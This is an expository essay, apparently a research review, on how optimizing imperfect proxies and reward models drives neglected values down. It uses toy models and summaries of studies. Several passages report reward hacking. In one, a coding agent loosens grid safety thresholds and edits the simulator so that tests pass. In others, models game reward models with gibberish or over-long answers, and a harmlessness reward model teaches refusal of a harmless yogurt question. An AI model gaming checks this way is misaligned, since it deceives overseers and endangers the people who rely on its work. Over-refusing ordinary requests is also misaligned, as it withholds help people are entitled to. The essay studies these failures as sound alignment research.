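Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing features to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy is like a deal that some of the parties would make without the others, and a fair deal among all of them would hardly leave everyone who had been absent with nothing. Together with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that the proxy's final state is not the best one, but not that it is worse than the present.

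Actual Balance does imply that. His example is a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. The department may gain by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all. The condition is also undemanding in that it uses only the order in which people rank states, so true utility need not be a precise quantity.

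The valley shows how the conditions differ. Suppose it starts at (2, 2, 2), with a true utility of 6 and half of the budget unspent. The system maximizes the mean, 2a + b, and the river's floor can vary.

| River's floor | True utility at the end | Change from the start | Best true utility with the river at its floor | Does Actual Balance hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | +0.9 | 7.0 | No |
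| −1 | 5.9 | −0.1 | 6.1 | No |
| −2 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 5.1 | Yes |
| −10 | −3.0 | −9.0 | −2.8 | Yes |
| −100 | −93.0 | −99.0 | −92.8 | Yes |

Minimal Balance holds in every row because the best state is always (3, 3, 3). It holds even in the top row, where the system leaves people better off than they were. Actual Balance is sufficient for harm, but the row with a floor of −1 shows that it is not necessary. In that row, a state with the river at its floor could be slightly better than the start, but the system divides the rest of the budget badly and reaches a state slightly worse than the start.

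Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove. It is the assumption that losing a certain feature entirely would be worse than the present, and Theorem 1 implies that the system will lose that feature entirely. This makes the argument easy to apply. To judge whether a proxy is dangerous, one can ask how low each neglected feature could go and whether anything could compensate. The answer is fairly clear for clean drinking water, but probably not for the look of a road sign.

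Neth also suggests a limit on how much effort people should put into finding and maximizing true utility instead of the proxy. The limit is the gap in utility between the best possible state and the proxy's final state. In the valley with a floor of −10, that gap is 12 points. The loss from the starting state is only 9, because the valley did not start in its best possible state.

All of these results describe where the optimization ends but not how long it takes. Neth says that predicting the time would require further assumptions about how the optimizer moves. A weak optimizer may stop early, while the proxy and true utility are still rising together.

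### When lowering a feature frees nothing

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on every loss of the neglected feature bringing some gain elsewhere. This condition seems not to hold for several kinds of neglected feature.

A system gains nothing by degrading a neglected feature that shares no resource with the features it values. Suppose crops and housing draw on 16 units of land and labour, while the river has its own 8 units, a cleaning crew that can do no other work. Letting the river decay frees nothing for crops, so the system has no reason to let it decay, but it also has no reason to prevent the decay.

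A neglected feature that depends on separate resources becomes less safe as the system becomes more capable. A manager who can only assign existing workers must leave the cleaning crew where it is, but one who can retrain the crew or sell its equipment does not. Almost everything people value uses some space, energy, money or attention, so resources tend to become less separate as the optimizer finds more ways to convert one into another.

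A neglected feature can also contribute to a valued one. Suppose each point of river quality adds 0.05 points to crop yield, because farmers irrigate with the water. No hypothesis values the river for itself, but the mean of 2a + b now gives it an indirect weight of 0.1. The system keeps river quality at about −0.4, and true utility is 6.5 instead of −3. Below that level, worsening the river would reduce crop yield by more than the freed resources could make up for, so the assumption of a strictly increasing cost no longer holds.

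This protection can be strong, but it lasts only as long as the river is the cheapest source of what the crops need. If someone drills wells that make river water unnecessary, the river loses its indirect weight and the system reduces it to its minimum level. The hypotheses and their probabilities do not change, so someone inspecting the system's values would not predict the river's decline.

The remaining case is a neglected feature that has always risen and fallen with a valued one. Suppose the valley's budget is 24 units in a dry year and 48 in a wet one, and its people have always divided it equally among crops, housing and the river. All three are at 3 in dry years and 4 in wet ones. Crop yield predicts river quality perfectly in these records, but a system that maximized crop yield would not protect the river. In a wet year, it would put nearly all 48 units into crops, which would reach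 5.6, while housing and river quality would fall to −10.

The rain caused the correlation in the records, but within any single year the features compete. Neth observes that Theorem 1 also covers this case, because it requires the proxy to be strictly increasing in the features it uses but doesn't require people to value those features. If x and y share a budget, someone who cares only about x but maximizes y, because the two have gone together in the past, gets the lowest possible x. This is one explanation for why correlations often disappear once someone optimizes for one of the correlated features.

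The outcome is better when raising the valued feature also improves the neglected one. Hedges between fields, for example, might raise yields by sheltering the crops and also clean the water that runs off into the river. A system that planted hedges to raise yields would then help the river as a side effect. But it would switch to fertilizer as soon as that raised yields more cheaply, because it gives no weight to the river.

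Sometimes sacrificing a neglected feature is correct. In another of Neth's examples, happiness and beauty take the same resources to produce, but a point of beauty is always worth twice as much as a point of happiness. Optimizing a proxy that counts only beauty drives happiness to its minimum, which also maximizes true utility. Minimal Balance fails here. People can safely leave out a feature that is a poor use of resources at every level, but someone has to know that beforehand.

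### Why down rather than up?

A natural objection is that a quantity the system ignores should rise about as often as it falls. If nobody is optimizing a quantity Y, then nobody is optimizing its negative either. Strong optimization therefore can't tend to lower every ignored quantity, because lowering Y raises its negative.

The argument is valid, and it shows that no result like Theorem 1 can hold for ignored quantities in general. If Y is the number of pebbles on the left bank of the river minus the number on the right bank, there is no reason to expect Y to change in either direction. River quality is different because improving it takes resources. The system ignores river quality and its negative, pollution, equally, but the cost function makes river quality fall and pollution rise.

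The pressure on a neglected feature therefore depends on the resources needed to maintain it, regardless of whether people value it. If an ugly concrete wall along the river needs constant repair, a system that ignores it will let it crumble, and people will be glad. Neglect does harm on the whole because the things people value tend to take a lot of resources to maintain. People put effort into clean water, safe machinery and working institutions because these would deteriorate without it, and they rarely put much effort into maintaining things they dislike.

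The starting point also matters. The symmetry argument treats the present as a random state of the world, which a random change is equally likely to improve or worsen. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this by comparing two agents that know nothing about what their designer wants. One also knows nothing about the world and acts more or less at random. The other understands the world very well and maximizes an arbitrary reward function.

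In the example of a humanoid robot, the ignorant agent falls over and lies on the floor, so the world stays about as good as it was. The capable agent rearranges the world to suit its arbitrary reward, perhaps into something nothing like the world people know. Since the great majority of possible arrangements are worth almost nothing to people, the capable agent does much worse than the ignorant one, even though its objective isn't hostile. An agent that deliberately minimized true utility would do worse still.

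Marklund and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the present is much better than a typical outcome of arbitrary optimization. They describe this as a feature of the settings they have in mind, and in their simplest model they assume that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. The assumption is plausible for a functioning power grid or a city, which people have spent decades bringing into an unusually good state, but less plausible for a place already in ruins.

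Their example of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid involves both a tradeoff and the feature's starting point. The agent is rewarded for reducing power outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The safety margin is a neglected feature that people chose deliberately, accepting occasional outages to have it. The agent can improve its score by reducing the margin, but not by increasing it.

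### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

Adding every feature to the hypotheses may not end the damage, because, as Neth notes, a proxy can also include all the features but combine them incorrectly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up this suggestion in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, which studies what they call tradeoff proxies. Like true utility, these proxies are continuous and strictly increasing in every feature that people care about. They differ from true utility only in how much of one feature they treat as worth giving up for another.

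Their theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. Suppose the feasible states are bounded, and pick any level of true utility below the highest available. Some tradeoff proxy brings people to that level or lower, however the optimizer works, if and only if some state on the frontier has true utility at or below that level. This is because, for any state on the frontier, some choice of trade-offs gives that state the highest proxy score.

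In an example by Cross and colleagues, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget for ingredients, it can serve a few excellent meals or many poor ones. At one end of the frontier between the two, the number of meals is as large as possible and customers get no satisfaction. An objective can strictly increase with satisfaction and still rank this state highest.

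The valley has such states too. If a hypothesis gives crops a weight of 1 and housing and the river 0.00001 each, its best state is about (4.6, −10, −10), which has a true utility of −15.4. Including every feature with terrible weights can therefore do more damage than omitting one and weighting the rest reasonably, since leaving the river out entirely gave a true utility of −3.

A proxy that values every feature at least never wastes resources that could have improved one feature without worsening the others, since its best states are always on the frontier. The theorem is only about which proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that it doesn't give the probability of a bad one, and that estimating this would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce. They add that a proxy can bring people down to the worst feasible state only if the set of feasible states has a rather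 unnatural shape.

Moderate errors in the weights may do little harm. With weights of 2, 1 and ½ on the valley's three features, instead of 1, 1 and 1, true utility ends at 8.3 out of a possible 9. So there is still a strong case for adding features if the system has some evidence about the weights.

The valley's curved budget limits the harm from a slightly wrong proxy. Suppose instead that the budget is a + b + c ≤ 9, with no feature below zero, and that the diminishing returns are in what people want, so that true utility is √a + √b + √c. The best state is again (3, 3, 3), worth 5.2. In that state, people would exchange a small amount of any feature for an equal amount of another. A system that had watched these exchanges might well settle on the proxy 1.01a + b + c, which includes every feature and is within 1% of the right exchange rates there. It would spend the whole budget on crops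 and end at (9, 0, 0), which is worth 3, because it would apply exchange rates learned near (3, 3, 3) to states where nobody had made any choices.

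## Situations far from the evidence

The kind of failure that the proxy 1.01a + b + c led to can also occur with a single feature, where the error is easier to follow.

Suppose x is the amount of fertilizer on a plot of land. Farmers have only ever used between 0 and 10 units, and the true value of using x units is x − x²/400. The x² term stands for damage to the soil, which subtracts only 0.25 points at x = 10 but grows much faster than the benefit. True value peaks at 100 when x = 200, returns to zero at x = 400 and falls to −1,500 at x = 1,000.

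A system fits hypotheses of the form wx to the farmers' results and gets a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.01 for w. The fit is very good for x between 0 and 10, where 0.98x is always within 0.05 of the true value. At x = 1,000, however, the mean score is 980 with a standard deviation of 10, and the true value is 248 standard deviations below the mean.

A cautious system might score each amount by the mean minus two standard deviations. With these hypotheses, that gives 0.96x, which also rises without limit. The cautious system therefore uses as much fertilizer as it can get, as a system that maximizes the mean does.

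Now suppose the system's hypotheses have the form x + qx², where q has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.002. The true q is −0.0025, only 1.25 standard deviations below the mean. The mean score is x, because hypotheses that curve upwards cancel those that curve downwards. But the standard deviation of the score is 0.002x², so the cautious score is x − 0.004x². This peaks at x = 125, where the true value is about 86.

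| x | True value | Mean of wx | Cautious score for wx | Mean of x + qx² | Cautious score for x + qx² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.75 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 125 | 86 | 122.5 | 120 | 125 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 196 | 192 | 200 | 40 |
| 400 | 0 | 392 | 384 | 400 | −240 |
| 1,000 | −1,500 | 980 | 960 | 1,000 | −3,000 |

Caution works here only because some hypotheses bend downwards. Averaging fails even though half of them do.

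Averaging still fails when there is only a little evidence of a bend. If the mean of q moves from 0 to −0.0001, the mean score peaks at x = 5,000, where the true value is −57,500. The peak falls where the true value is positive only if the mean of q reaches at least half of the true curvature.

The farmers' results are a poor source for that estimate because the bend is so small where they work. It subtracts 0.25 points at x = 10 and 25 at x = 100. If every observation has the same random error, one observation at x = 100 gives as precise an estimate of q as 10,000 observations at x = 10.

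### How the form of a model sets its extrapolation

A linear model can only continue in a straight line. A neural network can fit curves, but it learns where to bend from data, so it is not necessarily safer far from that data. Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Such a network approximates a curve by joining straight pieces, and beyond its last bend it continues in a straight line.

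Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that a network's predictions usually become linear close to the training data. They prove that the predictions of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, trained in infinitely small steps, approach a line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training data. In the fertilizer example, a network that continued the true slope at x = 10 (0.95) would give x = 1,000 a score of about 950.

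The networks in these experiments failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions, provided the training data varied in every direction. When one input was constant throughout training, the errors outside the data were much larger. The lava robot's training map had this defect because its lava feature was zero everywhere.

More data of the usual kind improves the fit without changing this behaviour. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small ReLU networks to x² between −3 and 3. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error about eightfold, but the number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points mostly led to better placement of the bends within the training range.

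Other kinds of unit continue the same curve differently. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off in both directions, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are standard in language models, grew on both sides but far too slowly. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the correct answer is 40,000. All of these networks fitted the training range almost exactly.

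Rocha and colleagues argue that a model extrapolates correctly only if it can represent the true function exactly and the data determine which of its functions is the true one. A ReLU network trained on data from both sides of the corner in |x| extrapolates it almost perfectly. But a network trained on 3 teeth of a 50-tooth sawtooth does not produce the other 47, although it could represent them. For value hypotheses, realizability meets the first condition, and meeting the second requires evidence from the right places.

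A system may not need exactness to go a short way beyond its data. The GELU network followed x² fairly closely out to twice the training range, but a strong optimizer has no reason to stop there.

A system's confidence also can't be relied on to fall as its inputs move away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when a ReLU network sorts inputs into classes, its confidence in some class approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The theorem applies only if inputs can grow without limit, and some can't, such as the brightness of a pixel.

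Hein and colleagues contrast this with models that add up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Every bump fades with distance, so such a classifier rates every class about equally likely when an input is far from all the examples. A *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that usually gives similar values to nearby inputs, is similar. If the assumed similarity between inputs follows a bell-shaped curve, the process's mean is the prior mean, which the designer assumed beforehand, plus a sum of such bumps. Far from the data, the mean returns to the prior mean and the standard deviation to its original size.

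Whether this helps depends on the prior mean. With a prior mean of zero, the estimated value of fertilizer falls back towards zero once x is well past 10, and a maximizer stays near the amounts farmers have tried. With a prior mean of 20, every distant amount looks about twice as good as any they have tried. With a prior mean of x, the system again chooses as much fertilizer as possible.

Rocha and colleagues report a finding by Kang and colleagues that, as inputs become stranger, networks with many inputs tend to drift towards a constant, the single prediction that would have had the lowest average error in training. They consider this more dangerous in one respect than predictions that keep rising or falling along a line, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion. For a system that maximizes scores, however, the constant seems less dangerous. A middling score does not beat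 the best familiar option, so the optimizer chooses it only when the familiar options within reach are all worse.

### What bounding the scores changes

Since the scores in the fertilizer example grow without limit, a designer might restrict them to a fixed range. Suppose the system replaces every score below 0 with 0 and every score above 100 with 100 under each hypothesis before averaging. Hypotheses of the form x + qx² that curve upwards can then no longer outweigh the others by thousands of points. The average now peaks at about x = 155, where the true value is 95, which is better than the 86 that the cautious system achieved.

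The result depends on where the designer sets the limit. With an upper limit of 1,000, the average peaks near x = 1,000, where the true value is −1,500. With a limit of 100, nearly all the linear hypotheses reach 100 by x = 106 and stay there, so the system has no preference between 106 units of fertilizer and 1,000. Bounding limits how much any one hypothesis can add to the average, but it does not make a hypothesis assign lower utility to larger amounts of fertilizer.

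Even a correct range of utility functions can leave the value of an unvisited state very uncertain. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent in front of two doors. Opening one gains the agent 10 points of gold, and opening the other loses it 100 points because there is a tiger behind it. The agent can first listen for the tiger, at a penalty of 1 point. It learns from an expert who already knows where the tiger is and therefore never listens, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about the penalty for listening.

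If listening always reveals the right door and delay is not discounted, listening first is worth 9 points, while picking a door at random is worth −45 on average. An agent that knew only that rewards lie between −100 and 10 could not tell which option was better. If it assumed the worst about every unvisited state, it would assign listening a penalty of 100 points and pick a door at random, but it would listen if it assumed a penalty below 55. Vuorio and colleagues note that many reward functions explain the same demonstrations equally well, and they have the designer supply a separate prior for the penalty for exploring states that the expert never visits.

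### A proxy that peaks at the worst state

Cross and colleagues prove a theorem that limits what testing a proxy widely before using it can guarantee. The world in their model has n variables, each between 0 and 1. True utility f and the proxy g are continuous functions of these variables, and both take every value from 0 to 1. A test samples states at random, and a proxy passes if the probability of an error larger than α is below β.

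By their theorem, for any α and β above zero, however small, some proxy passes the test and has its only maximum at a state where true utility is zero. The proof builds one from f:

1. Trim f slightly, so that its highest values fall below 1 and its lowest rise above 0. If the trimming is smaller than α, these changes do not count as errors.
2. Add a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the worst state.
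3. Add a narrow downward spike somewhere else, so that the proxy also takes the value 0.
4. Narrow both spikes until the probability that a sampled state falls inside either one is below β.

As the optimizer grows stronger, it concentrates on the only state with a score of 1, and expected true utility falls to zero. The scores in this model are already bounded, so bounding them does not prevent this failure.

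Each spike must have a low probability of being sampled, but it can still be wide if there are many variables. Suppose β is 0.1% and the test samples all states evenly. With one variable, each spike can cover only about 0.05% of the range. With ten variables, a cube that contains 0.05% of all states spans about 47% of each variable's range.

The proof works because g can pass the test despite a few large errors. If g were within α of f at every state, the state with the highest g could be at most 2α worse than the best one. Being this close at every state is a far stronger requirement, and no sample of states can establish it without further assumptions about f and g.

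Cross and colleagues use a railway junction to illustrate a simpler version of the theorem, for a world with finitely many states. Two trains are approaching, and an AI system sets a switch for each. People prefer both trains to go straight on. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
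| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but a system that maximizes it chooses the fourth and crashes the trains. If people rate no state as perfect, any test that tolerates an error on even one state will pass some proxy of this kind. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so even a test that allowed errors on only one setting in a million would be too lenient.

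If people gave the best setting a perfect 1.0, the proxy would have to be wrong about both that setting and the crash, because otherwise the two would tie. It could then pass only if the test allowed errors on half of the settings. The more states people consider perfect, the more errors a test can safely allow.

Like their theorem on trade-offs, this one proves only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked proxy as rather unnatural and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Averaging would also reduce the effect of a mistake that only one hypothesis makes. If nine of ten equally probable hypotheses were right about the junction and the tenth was the proxy in the table, the crash would have an average score of only 0.1.

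The fertilizer example makes their caveat less reassuring. The hypothesis 0.98x is simpler than the true function, and it causes trouble without anyone having designed it to. Their theorem allows any distribution of test states that has a probability density, including one confined to familiar states. Even without a spike, a proxy could pass such a test and be wrong about every unfamiliar state.

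### Why an optimizer finds the errors

An optimizer that searches only for high scores can still end up in unfamiliar states. High scores often come from large errors in estimated utility, and such errors are more likely in states that the evidence doesn't cover.

Suppose a system scores 1,000 familiar plans and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, then chooses the plan with the highest score. The familiar plans are worth 0 on average and the unfamiliar ones −3, and true values have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The errors in the scores average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.1 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones. If the distributions are normal and the errors are independent, the highest-scoring familiar plan typically scores about 3.3 and is worth about 3.2. The highest-scoring unfamiliar plan typically scores about 7, so the system chooses it, even though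 it is worth only about −2.

A low average error does not ensure a good choice. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that a low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimization. For example, the linear fertilizer hypotheses have an error of at most 0.05 in the visited region, but at x = 1,000 the regret is 1,600 points.

In machine learning, the scores often come from a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to rate a system's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the outputs of the system that optimizes its scores. Those outputs depend on the reward model's mistakes.

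Training usually includes a penalty for departing from the system's initial behaviour. The best policy then changes the probability of each output in a simple way:

new probability ∝ initial probability × exp(score / τ),

where τ is the strength of the penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the reward model's accuracy therefore matters most on the outputs that this exponential factor favours. Suppose a certain output appears once in 1,000 attempts and scores 7τ higher than all the others. After optimization, it appears 52% of the time. If its high score was a mistake, an error on 0.1% of the original outputs now affects about half of them.

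Luo and colleagues observed this in a robot that learned to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward model, Robometer, rated each attempt from camera images. Given one success and one failure, it rated the success higher about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer. Training on Robometer's ratings raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the robot had done the task raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

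The untrained robot had already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts, so these were not remote situations. Wrong-drawer attempts became more common because they scored higher than the attempts they could replace, most of which made little progress. The researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements in a cube-stacking task would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. In the predicted arrangement, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, and wrong stacks did not increase in the other two.

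*Position* (2026) describes a similar weakness in other robot reward models, whose scores kept rising during videos of failed attempts. These models give too much weight to signs of progress that accompanied success in their training data.

Language models provide cases further from the training data. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that nonsense produced by optimization outscored good reference answers, with averages of 33.6 and 43.8 against 17.5. Random nonsense averaged −3.4, so the high scores came from searching for nonsense that the reward model overrated, not from unfamiliarity alone.

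Milder cases are easy to mistake for good behaviour. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that a reward model for harmlessness rewarded language models for refusing to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, not used in the training, penalized the same refusals. Refusing is the right response to a dangerous request, and the first reward model apparently generalized this to harmless requests.

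The damage may appear only after a period of real improvement. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained to answer medical questions, using a score based on written criteria. Its score on a reference measure, tested on different medical questions, at first rose with the training score and peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps. The training score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the reference score had fallen below its peak.

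*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a purer case of extrapolation in a legal reasoning model. The model's training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and its answers lengthened until they reached the maximum allowed. This resembles the fertilizer example, in which a system whose score always rises with x stops only when the supply runs out.

A system can also select wrong answers without any training, by writing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In one example from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a long, methodical but wrong answer scored higher than 99.8% of the answers in the comparison. The paper suggests that writing more answers makes this problem worse because the larger set contains more elaborate ones.

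### Calibration at extremes

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski distinguishes two problems that calibration (correcting scores using their track record) might address. *Regressional Goodhart* is the predictable disappointment of choosing the option with the highest noisy estimate. *Extremal Goodhart* arises because a proxy can relate to true utility differently at extreme values than at ordinary ones.

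Calibration helps a good deal with regressional Goodhart. A system that had tried many of the unfamiliar plans in the earlier example would learn that a score of 7 means a true value of about −2, and would choose a familiar plan instead.

Bayesian updating alone does not provide this correction. As Demski points out, a Bayesian system can collect many observations that show a systematic bias in its estimates and still keep the bias, unless its prior was right to begin with. For example, the linear fertilizer hypotheses give scores slightly too low at x = 4 and slightly too high at x = 10. More data from the visited region cannot remove both errors, because no straight line through the origin fits both points.

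Extremal Goodhart is harder to correct because data is lacking. Demski observes that a calibrated learner is guaranteed only to become accurate eventually, or at a certain rate. In the farmers' records, scores up to 9.8 are accurate to within 0.05, so a calibration method that used only these records would leave a score of 980 almost unchanged.

If the system increased x gradually and someone measured the results, the error in the linear score would show up while more fertilizer was still doing some good. At x = 100, the linear score would be 98 and the measured value 75. But a system that went straight from 10 to 1,000 would get its first correction after it had ruined the soil.

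Some evidence suggests that calibration can survive a moderate change of circumstances. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, while a small language model trained against it. Over 25,600 answers per training run, the estimates differed from the actual frequencies by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. The average reward never exceeded the true rate of correct answers, so the language model had not learned to inflate its score. This is a good result, because many reward models fail when the answers they score change during training. But the questions had known answers and the language model was small, so this may not have been a hard test of the reward model.

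## Why the hypotheses err together

The calibrated reward model was easy to check because its questions had known answers. When nobody knows the true value of a plan, a system can still compare its hypotheses with one another. It seems reasonable to trust the average if ten of them give the plan similar scores, and to be careful if the scores are far apart. In machine learning, the hypotheses are often several reward models trained for the same task, called an *ensemble*.

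Agreement among hypotheses is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. *Shared error* is the part of their mistakes that they have in common. Averaging the hypotheses does not reduce it, and comparing them does not reveal it.

### Two parts of an error

Suppose hypothesis j gives a state the score U + c + uⱼ, where U is the state's true utility, c is an error every hypothesis makes, and uⱼ is an error only hypothesis j makes. When the system averages the hypotheses' scores, the separate errors partly cancel, but c remains in full. Subtracting one hypothesis's score for the state from another's leaves only the separate errors.

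Let each hypothesis's error have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across states, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two hypotheses. Then c has a variance of r and each uⱼ a variance of 1 − r, all independent of one another. For m hypotheses,

variance of the average's error = r + (1 − r)/m

expected disagreement = 1 − r,

where disagreement means the sample variance of the m scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive both results for panels of judges. They divide the squared deviations by m instead of m − 1, so their figure for disagreement among ten hypotheses is a tenth lower.

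With ten hypotheses, the formulas give these values:

| Correlation r | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Independent hypotheses that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The last column is m/(1 + (m − 1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, a million hypotheses are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

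As the correlation between the hypotheses' errors rises, the disagreement shrinks even though the average gets worse, because disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging reduces. At a correlation of 0.95, the ten scores are nearly identical and their average is hardly more accurate than any one of them.

Disagreement among the hypotheses can still help a system compare states. If r, the correlation between the hypotheses' errors, is the same everywhere but the errors get larger away from the evidence, disagreement grows in proportion, so states with more disagreement are riskier. But to estimate the average's error from disagreement, the system needs to know r. With ten hypotheses, it would multiply the disagreement by 1.1 if r were 0.5, but by 19 if r were 0.95.

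Shared error matters more when the system searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that picks the highest average score among K candidates, with errors whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If v is the variance of the average's error, the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true value by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation. (This leaves out any error that is the same for all candidates, which can't affect the choice.)

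With 1,000 candidates and ten hypotheses, the overstatement is at most 1.2 points if the errors are independent, 2.8 if their correlation is 0.5 and 3.6 if it is 0.95. At a correlation of 0.5, adding infinitely many hypotheses would only lower the limit from 2.8 to 2.6.

### What averaging does remove

At the railway junction, averaging protected against a mistake in one of ten hypotheses. It also protects when all ten are seriously mistaken, as long as each wrongly scores a different worthless state at 1 and the other nine correctly score that state at 0. A system that optimized any one hypothesis could end up in a worthless state. The mean score of each of these states is only 0.1, so a system that maximizes the mean prefers any state that all ten hypotheses score at 0.2 to any of them.

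Averaging over the hypotheses helps, but the benefit disappears when they make the same mistake. If all ten give a worthless state a score of 1, the mean is also 1.

The benefit also depends on how large the mistakes are. If one hypothesis with a 10% weight gave a worthless state 100 points and the rest gave it 0, the mean would be 10 and the median would be 0. A single extreme score therefore distorts the median less.

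Subtracting a penalty for disagreement protects against isolated mistakes even more strongly. If one hypothesis mistakenly assigns a state 1 and the other nine correctly assign it 0, the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the mean minus two standard deviations is −0.53. But when all ten hypotheses make the mistake, the standard deviation is zero and the state still scores 1.

### Where shared errors come from

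Hypotheses that use the same features omit the same things, as both of the valley's hypotheses omitted the river.

A shared mathematical form has a similar effect on extrapolation. The linear fertilizer hypotheses all continued in a straight line, so they agreed closely at amounts that would ruin the soil.

Training on the same data can also produce shared errors, but doesn't always. The lava robot's hypotheses all lacked evidence about lava, yet they disagreed widely about it. A gap in the data causes a shared error when the hypotheses fill it the same way. For example, if the better answers in a set of comparisons also tend to be longer, many reward models may learn to reward length.

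The people who judge the answers can introduce errors too. If most raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, every reward model trained on their judgements will tend to favour confident answers. Hiring more raters who make the same mistake makes that preference look better supported.

Finally, reward models usually start from a language model already trained on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Models that share a pretrained network start with the same representation of text, so changing the order of the preference data may not make them very different.

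### How more data can hide the problem

More evidence usually reduces disagreement between the hypotheses, even when it doesn't reduce the error. In the route planner example, the two hypotheses are penalties of one and six points per unpaved kilometre. Suppose the true penalty is one point, but drivers also enjoy scenery, which the planner has no input for.

In the recorded trips, drivers choose between a paved coastal road that takes 30 minutes and an inland road that takes 27 minutes and has 2 km unpaved. The view from the coastal road is worth 5 points to them, which makes that road 4 points better overall. Under the same model of choice as before, they take it 75% of the time. The one-point hypothesis predicts 43%, and the six-point hypothesis predicts 92%.

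Both predictions are wrong, but the second fits the choices better on average. After 100 typical trips, the odds in its favour are about 1,700 to 1. The planner then faces the earlier choice between a 20-minute route with 3 km unpaved and a 32-minute paved route, but this time neither route has a view. It chooses the paved route, which is 9 points worse for the driver.

Someone could still notice this mistake, because 75% over 100 trips would be very unlikely if the hypothesis predicting 92% were true. Giving the planner more hypotheses can hide the mistake. If it considers every possible penalty, the posterior settles around 3.5 points per kilometre, which predicts the observed 75% exactly. The remaining hypotheses then agree with one another and with the data, although their penalty is about three and a half times the true value.

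Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign it. Over many observations, the odds come to favour the hypothesis that assigns the evidence the higher log probability on average, whether or not it is true. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses for which this average is highest. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the result in 2006 to models with infinitely many parameters.

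The "closest" hypothesis here is the one that best predicts the kind of evidence the system collects, but it can still be badly wrong about states that the evidence doesn't cover. With 100 times as many farmers' results, the standard deviation of the fertilizer slope would fall from 0.01 to about 0.001. The spread of scores at 1,000 units would then fall from 10 to 1, but the error would stay at about 2,480.

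The posterior may also fail to settle, as Demski feared, for instance when two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. This may make a shared error easier to detect, because beliefs that keep changing give the system's designers a reason to look for a missing hypothesis.

### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested how far ensembles protect language models from bad reward models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They could then train a language model on the small models' scores and use the gold model to check whether its answers really improved.

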